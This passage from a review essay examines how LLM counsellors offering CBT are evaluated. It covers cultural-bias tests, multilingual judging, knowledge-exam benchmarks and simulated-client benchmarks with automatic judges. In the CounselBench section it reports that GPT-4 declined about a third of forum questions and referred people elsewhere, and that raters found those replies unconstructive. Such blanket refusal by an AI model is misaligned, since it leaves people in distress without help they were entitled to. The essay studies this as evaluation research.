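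The newest swap test, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), examined pain care rather than therapy. It covered the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen families and did not find the racial and sex disparities that researchers have documented in people's assessment of pain. The result is least certain for decisions about opioids, where the data could not exclude gaps of around 20 percentage points. The same model's answers changed more between technical settings, such as having reasoning switched on or off, than between patients of different races. The paper therefore recommends auditing each deployed version separately, using several names per group, and reporting the smallest effect the test could have detected. A swap test of CBT could adopt all three recommendations.

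A swap test of single replies will still miss anything that develops over a conversation. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), which tested an auditing method in Spanish with three LLMs, points out that effects can build up, grow or reverse over many turns. In a full CBT session, a small misjudgement in the first few minutes could therefore affect the rest of the conversation. The paper adds that people from different backgrounds phrase the same request differently, a difference the design deliberately removes.

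### When the client only hints at a culture

Clients seldom state their culture outright the way test prompts do. *CCBENCH* (Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues, 2026) instead reveals it through earlier conversations. It uses 60 fictional people from Afghan, Burmese, Chinese, Māori, Nepali and Vietnamese backgrounds and randomly selects which of their culture's values each person holds. For example, reluctance to ask questions is a norm based on two Afghan values, respect for authority and politeness. A person who holds both values follows the norm, and a person who holds neither avoids it. A person who holds only one is considered neutral, and the test leaves the norm out for them.

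Each person then had 18 conversations with an AI assistant in which these norms appeared, for example through a formal greeting, a mention of halal food or a habit of deferring to elders. The model under test read these conversations and then answered a health question taken from a real forum. GPT-5.2 judged whether the answer suited the person. Mental health was one of 12 topics, and none of the exchanges was CBT.

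The table gives the share of norms that two of the models accommodated.

| What the model knew | GPT-5.2: norms the person follows | GPT-5.2: norms the person avoids | Gemini 2.5 Pro: follows | Gemini 2.5 Pro: avoids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the health question | 3.5% | 47.3% | 2.1% | 38.2% |
| Earlier conversations | 6.5% | 51.7% | 4.9% | 45.3% |
| Conversations, with an instruction to look for cultural cues | 10.3% | 52.5% | 10.5% | 46.9% |
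| A list of the person's norms | 22.2% | 50.9% | 26.7% | 39.4% |

In the first row, GPT-5.2 satisfied nearly half of the "avoids" norms when it knew nothing about the person. The earlier conversations added only about four points. Varadarajan and colleagues interpret the "avoids" figure as resistance to stereotyping, but most of it reflects the model's default, because an ordinary Western answer also suits somebody who no longer follows the custom.

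The low figures for norms that people follow are more telling, though I doubt that they are as bad as they look. Even with the norms listed in front of it, GPT-5.2 accommodated fewer than a quarter, which suggests that the checklist asked for more than one answer could sensibly contain. A good reply about a rash need not mention elders. GPT-5.2 also generated the conversations and the checklists, and its verdicts agreed with those of two human annotators only 64% and 62% of the time. (The annotators agreed with each other 74% of the time.)

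Both models did better when told to look for cultural cues, so they had failed partly because they didn't use information they already had. This matches the case of the user in the Brown study whose stated family values made no difference to the advice. Such an instruction is easy to add to an AI counsellor's system prompt, but on these figures it would not fix most of the problem.

### Languages other than English

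A counsellor has to understand distress in the client's language before responding to it. Xu and Abdullah (2026), in *Creating Multilingual Mental Health Dialogue Datasets*, started from 12 English profiles of depressed patients and changed only the nationality and the language. GPT-4o mini then played a therapist and interviewed each simulated client in English, Mandarin, Hindi or Bengali. Five models read the interviews two clients at a time and judged which client was more severely depressed, a task on which guessing would be right half the time.

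| Model judging | English | Mandarin | Hindi | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 95% | 86% | 88% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 94% | 85% | 83% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 98% | 85% | 67% | 63% |
| Qwen3 8B | 89% | 80% | 73% | 71% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% | 76% | 65% | 45% |

Every model did best in English. The two larger models scored up to about ten points lower in other languages. The three small models scored between 18 and 39 points lower in Bengali, where Llama did no better than guessing. This matters because developers concerned about privacy may prefer a small model that runs on their own machines.

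The design leaves two explanations open. The models may judge worse in Hindi, or the simulated clients, which a language model played from an English profile, may express their symptoms less clearly in Hindi. Clinicians who speak Hindi could judge the same interviews to determine which explanation is right. Until then, there is little reason to trust the score one model gives another's session in Bengali. *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models* (2026) raises the related concern that shifts between English and Chinese in judgements of stigma and depression severity could lead to unequal screening.

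A counsellor that is fluent in a client's language but knows only the dictionary word for "panic attack" could still miss the client's description of one. *Cultural Adaptations, Efficacy, and Acceptability of Psychological Interventions for Mental Health*, a review of therapy for refugees, describes how CBT programmes use people's own words for distress. Some Cambodians attribute their symptoms to an overload of "khyâl", which they believe happens when blood rushes into the head, and some Syrians call panic "noba".

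### Culturally adapted LLM counsellors

Forane, Ezugwu and colleagues (2026), in *An Ubuntu-Guided Large Language Model Framework for Cognitive Behavioral Mental Health Dialogue*, tried to build cultural adaptation into the model. Ubuntu is an African philosophy that stresses interconnectedness and the well-being of the community. The team rewrote a set of CBT dialogues to reflect this philosophy and trained an existing LLM on them.

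They changed the material at two levels. On the surface, the model uses simpler language, greetings such as "Sawubona" and titles such as "Mama" and "Tata". At the deeper level, they reinterpreted two CBT techniques, behavioural activation and cognitive restructuring, in terms of communal and spiritual life. A depressed client might plan an activity that helps the family instead of the walk alone that a standard programme would suggest. Naz and colleagues' example of the Tamil translation that kept the trip to the pub shows why the deeper level matters.

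Clinical psychologists reviewed the model's work, and an automatic tool called UniEval scored the quality of its conversations. Forane and colleagues report that the model was empathetic and fitted the context, but no end users had tried it. Its effect on clients is therefore unknown and cannot be compared with Hall and colleagues' figure of 0.52 for human therapy. A trial could produce a comparable figure by randomly assigning South African clients to the adapted model or to the same model without the extra training.

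Adapting a model to a group, unlike adapting it to a person, also risks assuming that everyone in the group shares the same beliefs. Forane and colleagues include both biblical references and reverence for ancestors among the beliefs a chatbot may need to respect. One client will welcome reverence for ancestors and another will find it offensive, though both may answer to "Mama", so the model still has to find out what each client believes.

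### Four failures and how to detect them

"Cultural insensitivity" covers at least four faults, and a test that detects one can miss the others. The Vietnamese client Hays describes, who has conflicts at home and at work, could encounter all of them.

| Failure | What happens to him | What would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Not asking | The counsellor treats his anxiety at work and never learns about home | Raters who check whole sessions for missed openings |
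| Stereotyping once told | On hearing "Vietnamese", it assumes that he wants to obey his parents | Two clients from one group with opposite values |
| Treating a value as a distorted thought | It labels his duty to his family a "should" statement | Reviewers who know the culture, and the client's own view |
| Unidiomatic language | It addresses him in Vietnamese that no therapist would use | Native speakers who read the original text |

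Swap tests cannot detect the first failure, because the researcher states the client's culture in the opening message. GPT-4 showed this failure with the panic-attack client at Brown by never asking the question that would have revealed the custom. Raters do seem to notice when a therapist misses such an opportunity. For *Cultural Opportunities in Psychotherapy*, 210 therapists and trainees watched a video in which a therapist either explored a Muslim client's religion or missed the chance to. Those who saw the therapist explore it rated the therapist as more culturally humble, the alliance as stronger and the session as better. *Identification of cultural conversations in therapy using natural language processing models* (2024) looks at finding such conversations automatically. This would make it easier to compare LLM counsellors with the therapists in Kuo and colleagues' data, although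 counting the conversations would not show whether the questions were thoughtful or clumsy.

A test for stereotyping should compare how a counsellor responds to clients from the same cultural group, such as Hays's two American Indian women. Suggesting traditional healing to both would stereotype the woman raised in a European American family, while suggesting it to neither may fail the other woman. CCBENCH comes closest to this design, provided that the reader first subtracts the model's score when it is given no information about the person.

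The third failure, treating a duty the client endorses as a distorted thought, is the most specific to CBT. It is also the easiest for a scale to reward, because the CTRS gives points for finding and testing distorted thoughts. A direct test would present the counsellor with both duties that clients endorse and rigid rules that make them miserable, all phrased with "should", and check whether it asks about each one before challenging it. Researchers would need people from the culture to sort the thoughts into these two groups, but those people could only say what is usual, and the client would still have to say whether he wants to keep a particular duty.

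Trained observers can rate this kind of skill. In *Therapists' responses to cultural ruptures*, 88 white trainees watched videos of clients in race-related ruptures (strains in the relationship with the therapist) and recorded their responses. Coders rated the responses reliably, and the trainees tended to think they had done better than the coders judged. An automatic judge could be a poor substitute. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026) warns that a model may mistake emotional restraint that is normal in a client's culture for disengagement, and would then give a lower score to a counsellor who had respected that restraint.

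Unidiomatic language is the easiest problem to catch in the original language, but a reviewer who reads only an English translation will miss it. In Vietnamese, for example, the word for "you" depends on age and relationship, so a counsellor that chooses the wrong one can sound rude or oddly intimate from its first sentence.

It is still unclear whether raters with different backgrounds would score the same replies differently. *The Pursuit of Empathy* (2025) tested AI support for people with post-traumatic stress. Non-White raters gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet an average of 3.81 for empathy and White raters gave it 3.53, but the difference was not statistically significant. All the raters were native English speakers, and the "non-White" group combines people with little in common. The comparison also doesn't show whether raters who share the client's culture score replies differently, the case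 that matters most for the third and fourth failures.

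## Benchmarks built from exam questions and single replies

Reviewers who can spot a cultural misjudgement are too scarce for any team to convene a panel for every new model. To compare many models at low cost, researchers build benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a fixed way of scoring the answers. Four similarly named benchmarks, CBT-Bench, CounselingBench, PsychCounsel-Bench and CounselBench, test counselling through exam questions or single replies. Some models from 2024 beat human experts on exam questions about CBT, although raters of whole sessions found LLMs of that period weak at guided discovery.

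### CBT-Bench: knowledge questions

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *CBT-Bench*, set tasks at three levels. The first is 220 multiple-choice questions, some from the exams of two social work professors and the rest by CBT experts. In one, a client thinks "My partner is going to break up with me", and the therapist asks what it would mean about the client if that were true. The model has to choose whether the therapist is looking for an intermediate belief, a core belief or a thinking error. (It is the core belief.)

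Llama 3.1 405B answered 95.0% of the questions correctly and GPT-4o 94.1%, while two human experts averaged 90.7%. The models may have scored higher without knowing more CBT than the experts. Some questions probably have more than one defensible answer, and a model trained on the standard textbooks may pick the question writer's intended answer more often than a practitioner does.

### CBT-Bench: distortions and core beliefs

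For the second level, experts extracted situations and the thoughts that went with them from online forum posts, then labelled them. There are 146 examples for ten cognitive distortions, 184 for three broad core beliefs (helpless, unlovable and worthless), and 112 for 19 narrower beliefs such as "I am incompetent".

In one example, a couple put off their wedding because the man's parents asked him to build them a house. His partner thinks "His parents hate me" and "I will always be second in his life". The answer key lists all-or-nothing thinking, personalization and mind reading. Suppose a model answers mind reading and fortune telling. One of its two labels is in the key (a precision of 1/2), and it found one of the key's three (a recall of 1/3). The F1 score combines the two:

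F1 = 2 × (1/2 × 1/3) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.4

The published scores apply this formula to each label across the whole set and then average the results, with more weight on common labels. The model loses points here for fortune telling, even though "I will always be second" is plainly a prediction.

| Who answered | Knowledge (% correct) | Distortions (F1) | Three core beliefs (F1) | 19 core beliefs (F1) |
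|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 75.9 | 45.3 | 72.5 | 47.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.2 | 44.1 | 82.5 | 44.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 95.0 | 43.3 | 75.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-4o | 94.1 | 43.9 | 78.4 | 56.7 |
| Human experts | 90.7 | 49.1 | 77.6 | 54.6 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that LLMs struggle with distortions and the narrower beliefs, but a second pair of experts scored only 49 and 55 when matched against the first experts' labels (last row). A model that scored 50 on distortions would agree with those labels about as well as another professional does. The peer counsellors and LLM counsellors at Brown similarly disagreed when they classified identical thoughts.

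The test of three core beliefs rewards choosing too many labels. The experts labelled 162 of the 184 examples "helpless", 101 "unlovable" and 81 "worthless". From those counts, someone who ticked all three boxes for every client without reading the examples would get an F1 of about 79. That is higher than the scores of the human experts and four of the six models tested, including GPT-4o. Llama 3.1 8B came first partly because it ticked many boxes. It found 94% of the labels in the answer key, but a quarter of the labels it chose were wrong.

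The scores also don't show which mistakes matter. When a client who had recovered from cancer wrote, "Maybe cancer should have killed me," Llama 3.1 405B missed the label "I don't deserve to live". A counsellor who made the same mistake could overlook a suicide risk, but the label is rare, so missing it barely affects the model's score.

### CBT-Bench: replies to clients

The third level has 156 exercises from a 2022 training book by James Boswell and Michael Constantino, each with one client statement and an example reply. An expert who did not know which reply was which compared the LLM's with the book's on a scale from −2 (the book's is much better) to +2. Llama 3.1 405B averaged −0.01, Llama 3.1 8B −0.22 and GPT-4o −0.32.

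Zhang and colleagues write that all three models lag well behind humans, but −0.01 is a tie. Two specialists had polished the human replies for a textbook, which is a higher standard than a therapist meets in the middle of a session. However, one hired expert did nearly all the rating, after a co-author had scored a sample as a guide. Because the Brown psychologists reached opposite verdicts, a single rater's preferences are a weak basis for ranking models.

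In one exercise, a client is frustrated at having said hello to only one person at an event. Llama 3.1 405B asked what had held the client back, suggested anxiety or fear of rejection, and proposed smaller steps for next time. The book's therapist called going to the event and greeting a stranger a big accomplishment, and asked what that was like. Llama did worst on beginner exercises like this one, losing 55% of the comparisons, and won about as many as it lost on the advanced ones. The researchers attribute this to the beginner exercises being logically simpler and depending more on empathy.

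Another client objects to being asked about "catastrophic thoughts", saying that catastrophes are wars and natural disasters. The therapist in the book apologises for assuming that the term would fit. Llama 3.1 8B instead explained what catastrophizing really means. In the exercises on client resistance, all three models scored below the book on each of the four criteria.

GPT-4o answered 94% of the knowledge questions correctly, but its replies ranked last, partly because it used CBT terminology to correct clients. Sinha and colleagues found a similar mismatch in 2026. DeepSeek-R1-8B scored 96% on the knowledge questions, the best of four open models, but human reviewers rated its replies least effective, at 3.53 out of 5. Gemma 3 12B scored 80% and had the highest-rated replies, at 4.11. The two models ran with different prompting methods, which may account for some of that gap.

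### Licensing exams

Two other benchmarks are based on the exams that American counsellors take. Nguyen, Taher and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Align with Core Mental Health Counseling Competencies?*, built CounselingBench from 1,612 questions in online mock exams for the National Clinical Mental Health Counseling Examination. The questions accompany 138 case studies and cover five competencies. One question is about what a counsellor should do when they do not share a client's religious views, and the correct answer is to keep assessing how those beliefs may affect the counselling.

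GPT-4o scored 78%, above an average pass mark of 63%. Nguyen and colleagues put expert performance at 90%, but they took that figure from general medical exams, and no counsellors sat this test.

They also report that the models did well on intake and diagnosis and struggled with ethics and "core counseling attributes", the competency closest to empathy. The result for core attributes rests on only 23 of the 1,612 questions, so each is worth more than four percentage points. According to *National Clinical Mental Health Counseling Examination*, a description by the certifying body, NBCC, core attributes make up 15% of the real exam, which would be about 240 questions here. It's also debatable what many of the questions test, because the two psychiatrists who assigned each one to a competency disagreed on 767 of them, almost half.

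*PsychCounsel-Bench* (Zeng, 2025) used 2,252 questions based on a different exam, the National Counselor Examination, which has a pass mark of about 70%. GPT-4o got 94.4%, Llama 3.3 70B 91.2% and GPT-3.5 Turbo 82.5%. The sample question is how the psychologist Hans Eysenck would have classified Juanita, who is sociable, relaxed and energetic. A counsellor might never need to know the answer, "extroverted and stable", in their work.

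Four smaller models, including Mistral 7B, scored exactly 26.20%. Zeng attributes this to their limited capacity, but a technical fault is more likely. If a program always gives the same option, and that option is right 26.2% of the time, its weighted precision is 0.262 × 0.262, or 6.86%, which is the precision reported for all four models. The models, or the software that read their answers, evidently produced one option throughout. A version of Mistral 7B answered 76% of the knowledge questions in CBT-Bench correctly, so it can do better than guessing.

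Zeng accepts that passing the exam is "necessary but not sufficient" for competent counselling, and that the benchmark covers only English and American licensing standards. Calling a pass necessary is too strong outside licensed practice. The psychologists found the peer counsellors at Brown warmer than GPT-4, though those counsellors might well have failed exam questions about Eysenck.

### CounselBench and its hundred professionals

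*CounselBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tests what models write to people in distress, which a multiple-choice test cannot show. It uses 100 questions that people posted on CounselChat, a public forum where licensed therapists reply. GPT-4, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered each question, and the therapist's answer with the most votes served as the human comparison. One hundred mental health professionals rated the answers without knowing their source. Five rated each answer, for a total of 2,000 evaluations.

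| Dimension | GPT-4 | Llama 3.3 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Therapists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality (1 to 5) | 3.28 | 4.29 | 3.26 | 2.60 |
| Empathy (1 to 5) | 3.37 | 4.22 | 2.76 | 2.72 |
| Specificity (1 to 5) | 3.46 | 4.63 | 3.50 | 3.29 |
| Factual consistency (1 to 4) | 3.53 | 3.70 | 3.52 | 2.92 |
| Toxicity (1 to 5, lower is better) | 1.78 | 1.36 | 1.64 | 2.56 |
| Gave medical advice | 7% | 14% | 8% | 17% |

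Relative to the scale, Llama's lead over the therapists on empathy is larger than any in the reader experiments. Those experiments showed how much such a lead depends on the human writers, and these therapists were writing informal posts for a public forum. CounselBench also shows a difference between models. The same professionals, comparing answers with the same therapists, rated Llama 3.3 higher than the therapists on empathy by 1.5 points and Gemini 1.5 Pro level with them, so the lead over therapists does not hold for all three models.

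The professionals agreed well with one another. Their Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement, ranged from .72 to .83 across the five rating scales. Agreeing was probably easier for them than for the raters of whole sessions, because each professional saw four quite different answers to the same question together.

### Questions written to provoke failures

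Li and colleagues next asked ten of the professionals to write 120 questions designed to provoke six faults, 20 for each. Nine models answered the questions, and five other professionals judged whether the intended fault had appeared. The table shows how often this happened for four of the models.

| Fault | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names a specific medication | 5% | 0% | 0% | 47% |
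| Suggests a specific therapy technique | 20% | 20% | 50% | 85% |
| Speculates about symptoms | 15% | 45% | 37% | 60% |
| Is judgmental | 25% | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Is apathetic | 70% | 20% | 20% | 15% |
| Makes unsupported assumptions | 40% | 35% | 25% | 15% |

GPT-5, the newest of the nine models tested, was best or joint best at avoiding judgmental replies and assumptions, but worst on the three faults that involve clinical advice. Whether that makes it a worse counsellor depends on its role. The professionals objected to replies that suggested techniques such as CBT or mindfulness because the person on the forum had not been assessed. But an LLM counsellor that follows CBT is supposed to suggest techniques, and a rater using the CTRS would give it points for doing so skilfully. Caution can also make replies less helpful. In about a third of its replies to the forum questions, GPT-4 declined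 to answer and referred the person to a professional, and the most common complaint about its low-rated replies was that they were unconstructive.

Li and colleagues also tested whether language models could replace the professionals as judges. On the forum questions, most automatic judges gave higher scores than the experts. All the automatic judges gave every source the best possible toxicity score, and most found none of the toxic or incorrect sentences that at least two experts had flagged. They also all ranked Gemini above GPT-4, while the experts did the reverse, but this is weak evidence because the experts' scores differed by only 0.02.

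On the provocative questions, the judges' accuracy ranged from 63% to 74%. Faults occurred in about 26% of replies, so a judge that answered "no fault" every time would have been right about 74% of the time. The best F1 score for detecting faults was .50, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### Which tests still separate models

The knowledge questions in CBT-Bench are close to saturated, meaning scores are so near the maximum that they no longer distinguish good models from better ones. DeepSeek-R1-8B scored 96%, about two questions more than Llama 3.1 405B, which scored 95% and is about fifty times larger. With 220 questions, the margin of error on such scores is about three points either way. GPT-4o came nearly as close to the maximum on PsychCounsel-Bench.

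There seem to be no published scores on these exams for the strongest models of late 2026. They would very likely do well, and scores of 97% or 99% would be of little use for choosing between them. CounselingBench, at 78%, left more room for improvement. *Roleplaying with Structure*, a 2025 project that trained models on synthetic therapy conversations, still used it, along with the classification tasks from CBT-Bench. The project left out CBT-Bench's knowledge questions, which were saturated, but improvement on the classification tasks is also hard to interpret once a model agrees with the answer key as closely as a second expert does.

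The provocative questions in CounselBench distinguish between models best. The nine models suggest a specific therapy technique at rates ranging from 20% to 85%, and developers could change the behaviour behind these gaps. With 20 questions per fault, though, only large gaps are reliable.

High scores may also come from contamination, where a model's training data included the test questions or their answers. According to *CBT-Bench Dataset*, CBT-Bench's developers withhold the answers to the knowledge questions and score submissions with a separate tool, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that training data may still have included the knowledge being tested. The other tests are more exposed to contamination. The mock exams behind CounselingBench are online with their answers, the CounselChat posts date from before 2022, and the reference replies for the CBT exercises are in a published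 book. Zeng had a GPT model paraphrase the questions, which makes word-for-word recall harder, but a model could still recall the same facts.

Rewording the questions is one way to check whether a model has memorised them. *Can LLMs Move Beyond Short Exchanges to Realistic Therapy Conversations?* reports that across 18 models, high scores on public questions fell when experts rephrased the questions. Harder wording could explain some of that drop, but a model that understood the material should lose little. Prior exposure is not much of a problem for basic facts, which students also learn from textbooks. It matters when a case study is meant to test judgement but the model only has to remember the answer.

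### What the items leave out

One CBT-Bench question quotes a client saying "I feel like he doesn't care about me" and asks whether this is a thought, an emotion, a physical sensation or a feeling. The textbook answer is a thought, but telling an upset client "That's a thought, not a feeling" would be correct but unkind. Another question asks which strategy a therapist should use most often to help a client reach a new understanding, with guided discovery and direct advice among the options. A model can pick guided discovery and still lecture clients, which is roughly what raters saw in full sessions.

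*MiraMind* (2025) describes these benchmarks as mainly evaluating counselling behaviour or the quality of therapeutic responses. That description fits CounselBench and the third level of CBT-Bench, where the model writes a response, but not the exam questions, where it only selects a multiple-choice answer.

The classification tasks also give a model no way to answer that a client's thought is reasonable, because the sample prompt lists ten distortions and has no option for "none of these". A benchmark of this kind would therefore reward a model for labelling the Vietnamese client's duty to his family a "should" statement.

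In one core belief example, a person cannot afford to move out and keeps missing work because bruises on their face are hard to hide. The answer key is "helpless; unlovable". A model gets full marks for giving those two labels, but a counsellor who read that message should first want to know whether the person is safe.

Most questions about culture are general. One asks how to work with marginalised groups, and the wrong answers include encouraging clients to conform to the dominant culture. Answering correctly takes courtesy more than cultural knowledge. CounselingBench covers culture better, since 43 of its 138 cases describe clients from ethnic minorities and some clients were born outside the United States. But the case study states the client's background, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a model can discover it.

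None of the four tests lets the client respond. The person who greeted one stranger might have told Llama that fear of rejection was exactly the problem, or might have felt criticised and stopped talking. Learning which would require a conversation, and multi-turn benchmarks try to provide one with simulated clients.

### Why developers still use them

These tests are cheap. Comparing three models' replies in CBT-Bench took an expert about 24 hours at $60 an hour, or roughly $1,400. A computer can mark the 220 knowledge questions in seconds, and a developer can repeat them after every change of model without involving a client.

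These benchmarks also reveal gross ignorance, sometimes in models that a buyer would expect to do well. Nguyen and colleagues compared 13 models trained on medical text with the general models they were built from, and the general model scored higher in 10 of the 13 pairs. Meditron-7B, one of the medical models, answered 26% of the questions correctly. A clinic that chose it as a counsellor because of its medical training would have got a model that knew less than an ordinary chatbot, and could have found this out with an afternoon of testing.

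## Benchmarks with simulated clients and automatic judges

Researchers test an LLM counsellor by having a second language model play the client, which allows a two-way conversation without exposing anyone in distress to an untested counsellor. A third model, the automatic judge, scores the finished conversation in place of a human rater. A developer can run hundreds of these sessions overnight. But the score depends on all three models, so a high score may mean that the counsellor is good, that the simulated client was easy to counsel or that the judge was lenient.

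### From client profile to score

*TherapyGym*, which a team based mainly at Stanford released in March 2026, is a typical example. Each session starts from a profile of the client's history and beliefs. One profile describes a man who is building a website about his work overseas and tends to drop projects when they get difficult. His core beliefs are that he is undesirable and worthless, and his automatic thought is that the project may not be worth continuing. Each profile already sorts the client's problem into the categories a CBT therapist looks for, so every client suits the method. A client who is afraid for good reason, or who wants to honour a family duty, would not fit the format so easily.

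A model then plays this man, with instructions to be hesitant and to reveal his deeper concerns gradually. It can send only five messages of at most three sentences each, so any gradual disclosure has to fit within 15 sentences. The model's input also includes the client's automatic thought from the start. In Ruth's session, "She's finally noticed I can't do this job" came out only when the therapist asked what had gone through her mind, whereas a model playing Ruth could include it in its first message.

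The counsellor's two-sentence prompt tells the model that it is a professional CBT therapist working online and should be "colloquial and concise". The test therefore measures what a model does by default when told to act as a CBT therapist, which may differ from what it does when given a CBT manual.

Finally, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reads all ten messages, scores each CTRS item and answers four yes-or-no questions about safety. It tends to over-report safety problems. It flagged 21 of the 26 conversations in which experts thought the counsellor had neglected a crisis, but also flagged 31 others.

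### Why the models scored high on empathy and low on structure

In one experiment, eight models each talked to ten simulated clients played by o3-mini. The averages below are scaled to the usual 66 points.

| Counsellor | Score out of 66 |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 55 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 51 |
| GPT-5 | 50 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 45 |
| o3-mini | 43 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 41 |
| Phi 3.5 | 29 |
| Qwen3 4B | 19 |

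DeepSeek R1 has the highest average score in the paper, although the text names Gemini as the best model. Six of the eight models pass the competence threshold of 40 with five messages each. The community clinicians in Goldberg and colleagues' study did not pass it on average, even after training, but the set-ups are so different that the scores are probably not comparable.

All the models scored highest on Understanding and Interpersonal Effectiveness, with Gemini averaging 5.7 and 5.5 out of 6. Agenda and Homework scored lowest. These results look like the opposite of the Brown psychologists' finding that GPT-4 was organised but not warm enough.

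Much of the conflict arises because the studies make different comparisons. The psychologists compared GPT-4 with people, whereas *TherapyGym* compares a model's scores on different items. A model can therefore score highest on warmth and still be less warm than a person. Affrunti and Creed's human clinicians had a similar profile, also scoring highest on Interpersonal Effectiveness and lowest on Homework.

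The prompt explains part of the remaining difference. GPT-4 at Brown had instructions that led it through fixed phases, while these models had none. When *TherapyGym* used a program to rewrite the prompt for Qwen3 4B, without changing the model, its Homework score rose from 0.1 to 2.1, its Agenda score from 0 to 0.9, and its total from about 13 to 31.

Five messages also leave little room for an agenda and homework. But length cannot be the whole explanation, because the same small model reached 2.5 on Agenda after further training, still with five messages. Short conversations may have a larger effect on empathy scores, raising them because a judge is less likely to mark down sympathetic openings as repetitive when it reads five of them instead of 25.

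The judge's preferences could also explain the pattern of scores. Two CBT practitioners from the research team scored 20 conversations by the untrained Qwen3 4B without knowing which version of the model they were reading. They also scored Interpersonal Effectiveness and Understanding highest and Agenda and Homework lowest, so the pattern does not come from the judge alone. However, the judge, Claude, exaggerated it, giving Interpersonal Effectiveness 3.5 compared with the practitioners' 2.3, and Understanding 2.6 compared with their 1.6.

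The judge may also give higher scores to replies written in the style of LLMs. When the team trained a version of Qwen3 4B to imitate the replies of human CBT therapists, its Interpersonal Effectiveness score fell from 3.6 to 1.9. The training may have made the model worse, but it's also possible that the judge penalised the therapists' style. A real therapist's turn is often short and plain, and the judge may rate five in a row as cold because they don't each validate, summarise and ask a question.

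The same judge scored 133 sessions led by human counsellors, from a public collection called AnnoMI. It gave the better ones about 27 out of 66, well below Llama 4 Scout's score. However, these were motivational interviewing sessions, so they lost points for lacking a CBT agenda and homework, which their method does not require.

### Clients who agree too easily

The remaining explanation is that the simulated client is easy to counsel. If the client states the problem plainly and accepts every suggestion, a counsellor can score highly on Understanding by repeating what the client wrote.

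Simulated clients seem too easy to treat. For *MindEval*, Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues (2025) had ten psychologists pose as patients and compared their messages with those a model wrote for the same profiles. Most of the moments when a patient did not immediately agree or engage came from the psychologists. Experts who read the benchmark's conversations also said that the simulated patients shared information quickly and consistently accepted suggestions. When the team restricted the simulated patients more tightly, the patients fell into a few uniform types, such as one who never shares anything. *PatientAct* (2026) describes the same lack of resistance across earlier work, in which simulated clients readily accept a new way of seeing their problem and resolve core issues within one session.

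Expert guidance improves simulated clients only a little. In *CARE-Bench* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), ten psychologists chatted with simulated clients and wrote rules for each one. For instance, a disagreeable client should stubbornly reject suggestions at first and only later reveal helplessness. Two professionals then rated the clients on a seven-point scale. The rules raised the score for challenging the counsellor from 3.83 to 4.08, but this was still the lowest of six ratings, while staying in role scored over 6.

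There is less evidence about how much simulated clients withhold. To check its clients, *TherapyGym* had an annotator match 40 conversations to ten client profiles, and the annotator matched all 40 correctly. The paper takes this as a sign of faithful role-play. The result also suggests that the clients revealed a good deal in five short messages, although a detail such as the website would be enough to identify some of them.

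None of these benchmarks reports how often simulated clients misunderstand the counsellor, or say they understand just to comply, as real clients sometimes do. A language model playing a client can interpret "catastrophizing" without an explanation, so a counsellor who explains it badly may score no lower.

Cooperative clients affect scores as well as realism. *When Clients Stop Following* (2026) reports that cooperative clients inflate counsellors' scores through superficial empathy, and that general-purpose LLMs score highly by avoiding resistance. Wang and colleagues found that models did worse with clients who were low in openness or agreeableness. Clients low in openness dismissed journaling as useless for real problems. With clients low in conscientiousness, the models pushed tasks before dealing with the client's sense of helplessness. Given these results, cooperative clients probably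 account for some of the very high Understanding scores in *TherapyGym*, though its team did not test this by varying how much the clients resisted.

Newer simulators are designed to resist the counsellor. In tests with the simulator from *Beyond Compliance* (2026), counsellor models provoked resistance at rates of 39% to 52%, and most made limited progress afterwards. Those rates depend on how easily the simulator becomes resistant, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting how real clients would react. The simulator in *When Clients Stop Following* produces open resistance but may not reproduce passive withdrawal, and its measure may miss a client who changes the subject while seeming to cooperate. For example, it might miss Ruth's avoidance if she laughed, called Tuesday "a bit embarrassing" and moved on to her sister's wedding.

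### Five benchmarks compared

The benchmark *PSYCHEPASS* (Chen, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gives the simulated client a script that tests particular skills at set points, for example by having the client ask whether the counsellor remembers a conflict with the client's brother. The judge then picks the better of two counsellors who met the same client, instead of scoring each one. *PsychEval* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), another benchmark, uses whole courses of therapy built from published case reports.

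| Benchmark | Simulated client | Length | Client backgrounds | Scoring | Check against clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TherapyGym* | o3-mini or a small Gemma model, from CBT profiles | 10 messages | 106 profiles, expanded to 13,093 for training | Claude 3.7 on the CTRS | Two CBT practitioners, 116 conversations |
| MindEval | Claude Haiku 4.5, with a detailed life story | 20 or 40 messages | 50 profiles, about 10% with experience as a racial or cultural outsider | Claude Sonnet 4.5 on five 6-point scales | Four psychologists, 60 conversations |
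| CARE-Bench | Qwen2.5-Max, with rules from psychologists | One session | 500 Chinese profiles, from children to people over 65 | GPT-4o on scales for alliance, empathy and skills | Two psychologists, 100 conversations |
| PsychePass | Doubao 1.5 Pro, following a script | 40 to 50 turns | 100 profiles from a Chinese counselling platform | DeepSeek R1 picks winners on 12 qualities | Two counsellors, 30 cases |
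| PsychEval | GPT-5 reconstructs both sides of the dialogue | 6 to 10 sessions | 369 Chinese case reports, 148 of them CBT | A language model on 18 measures | None described in the main paper |

MindEval comes from Sword Health, a company that sells AI care and has its own clinician model. The company has a commercial interest in showing that general-purpose chatbots fall short, and its model is not among the 12 in the results. It released the code and the psychologists' ratings, so others can check the work.

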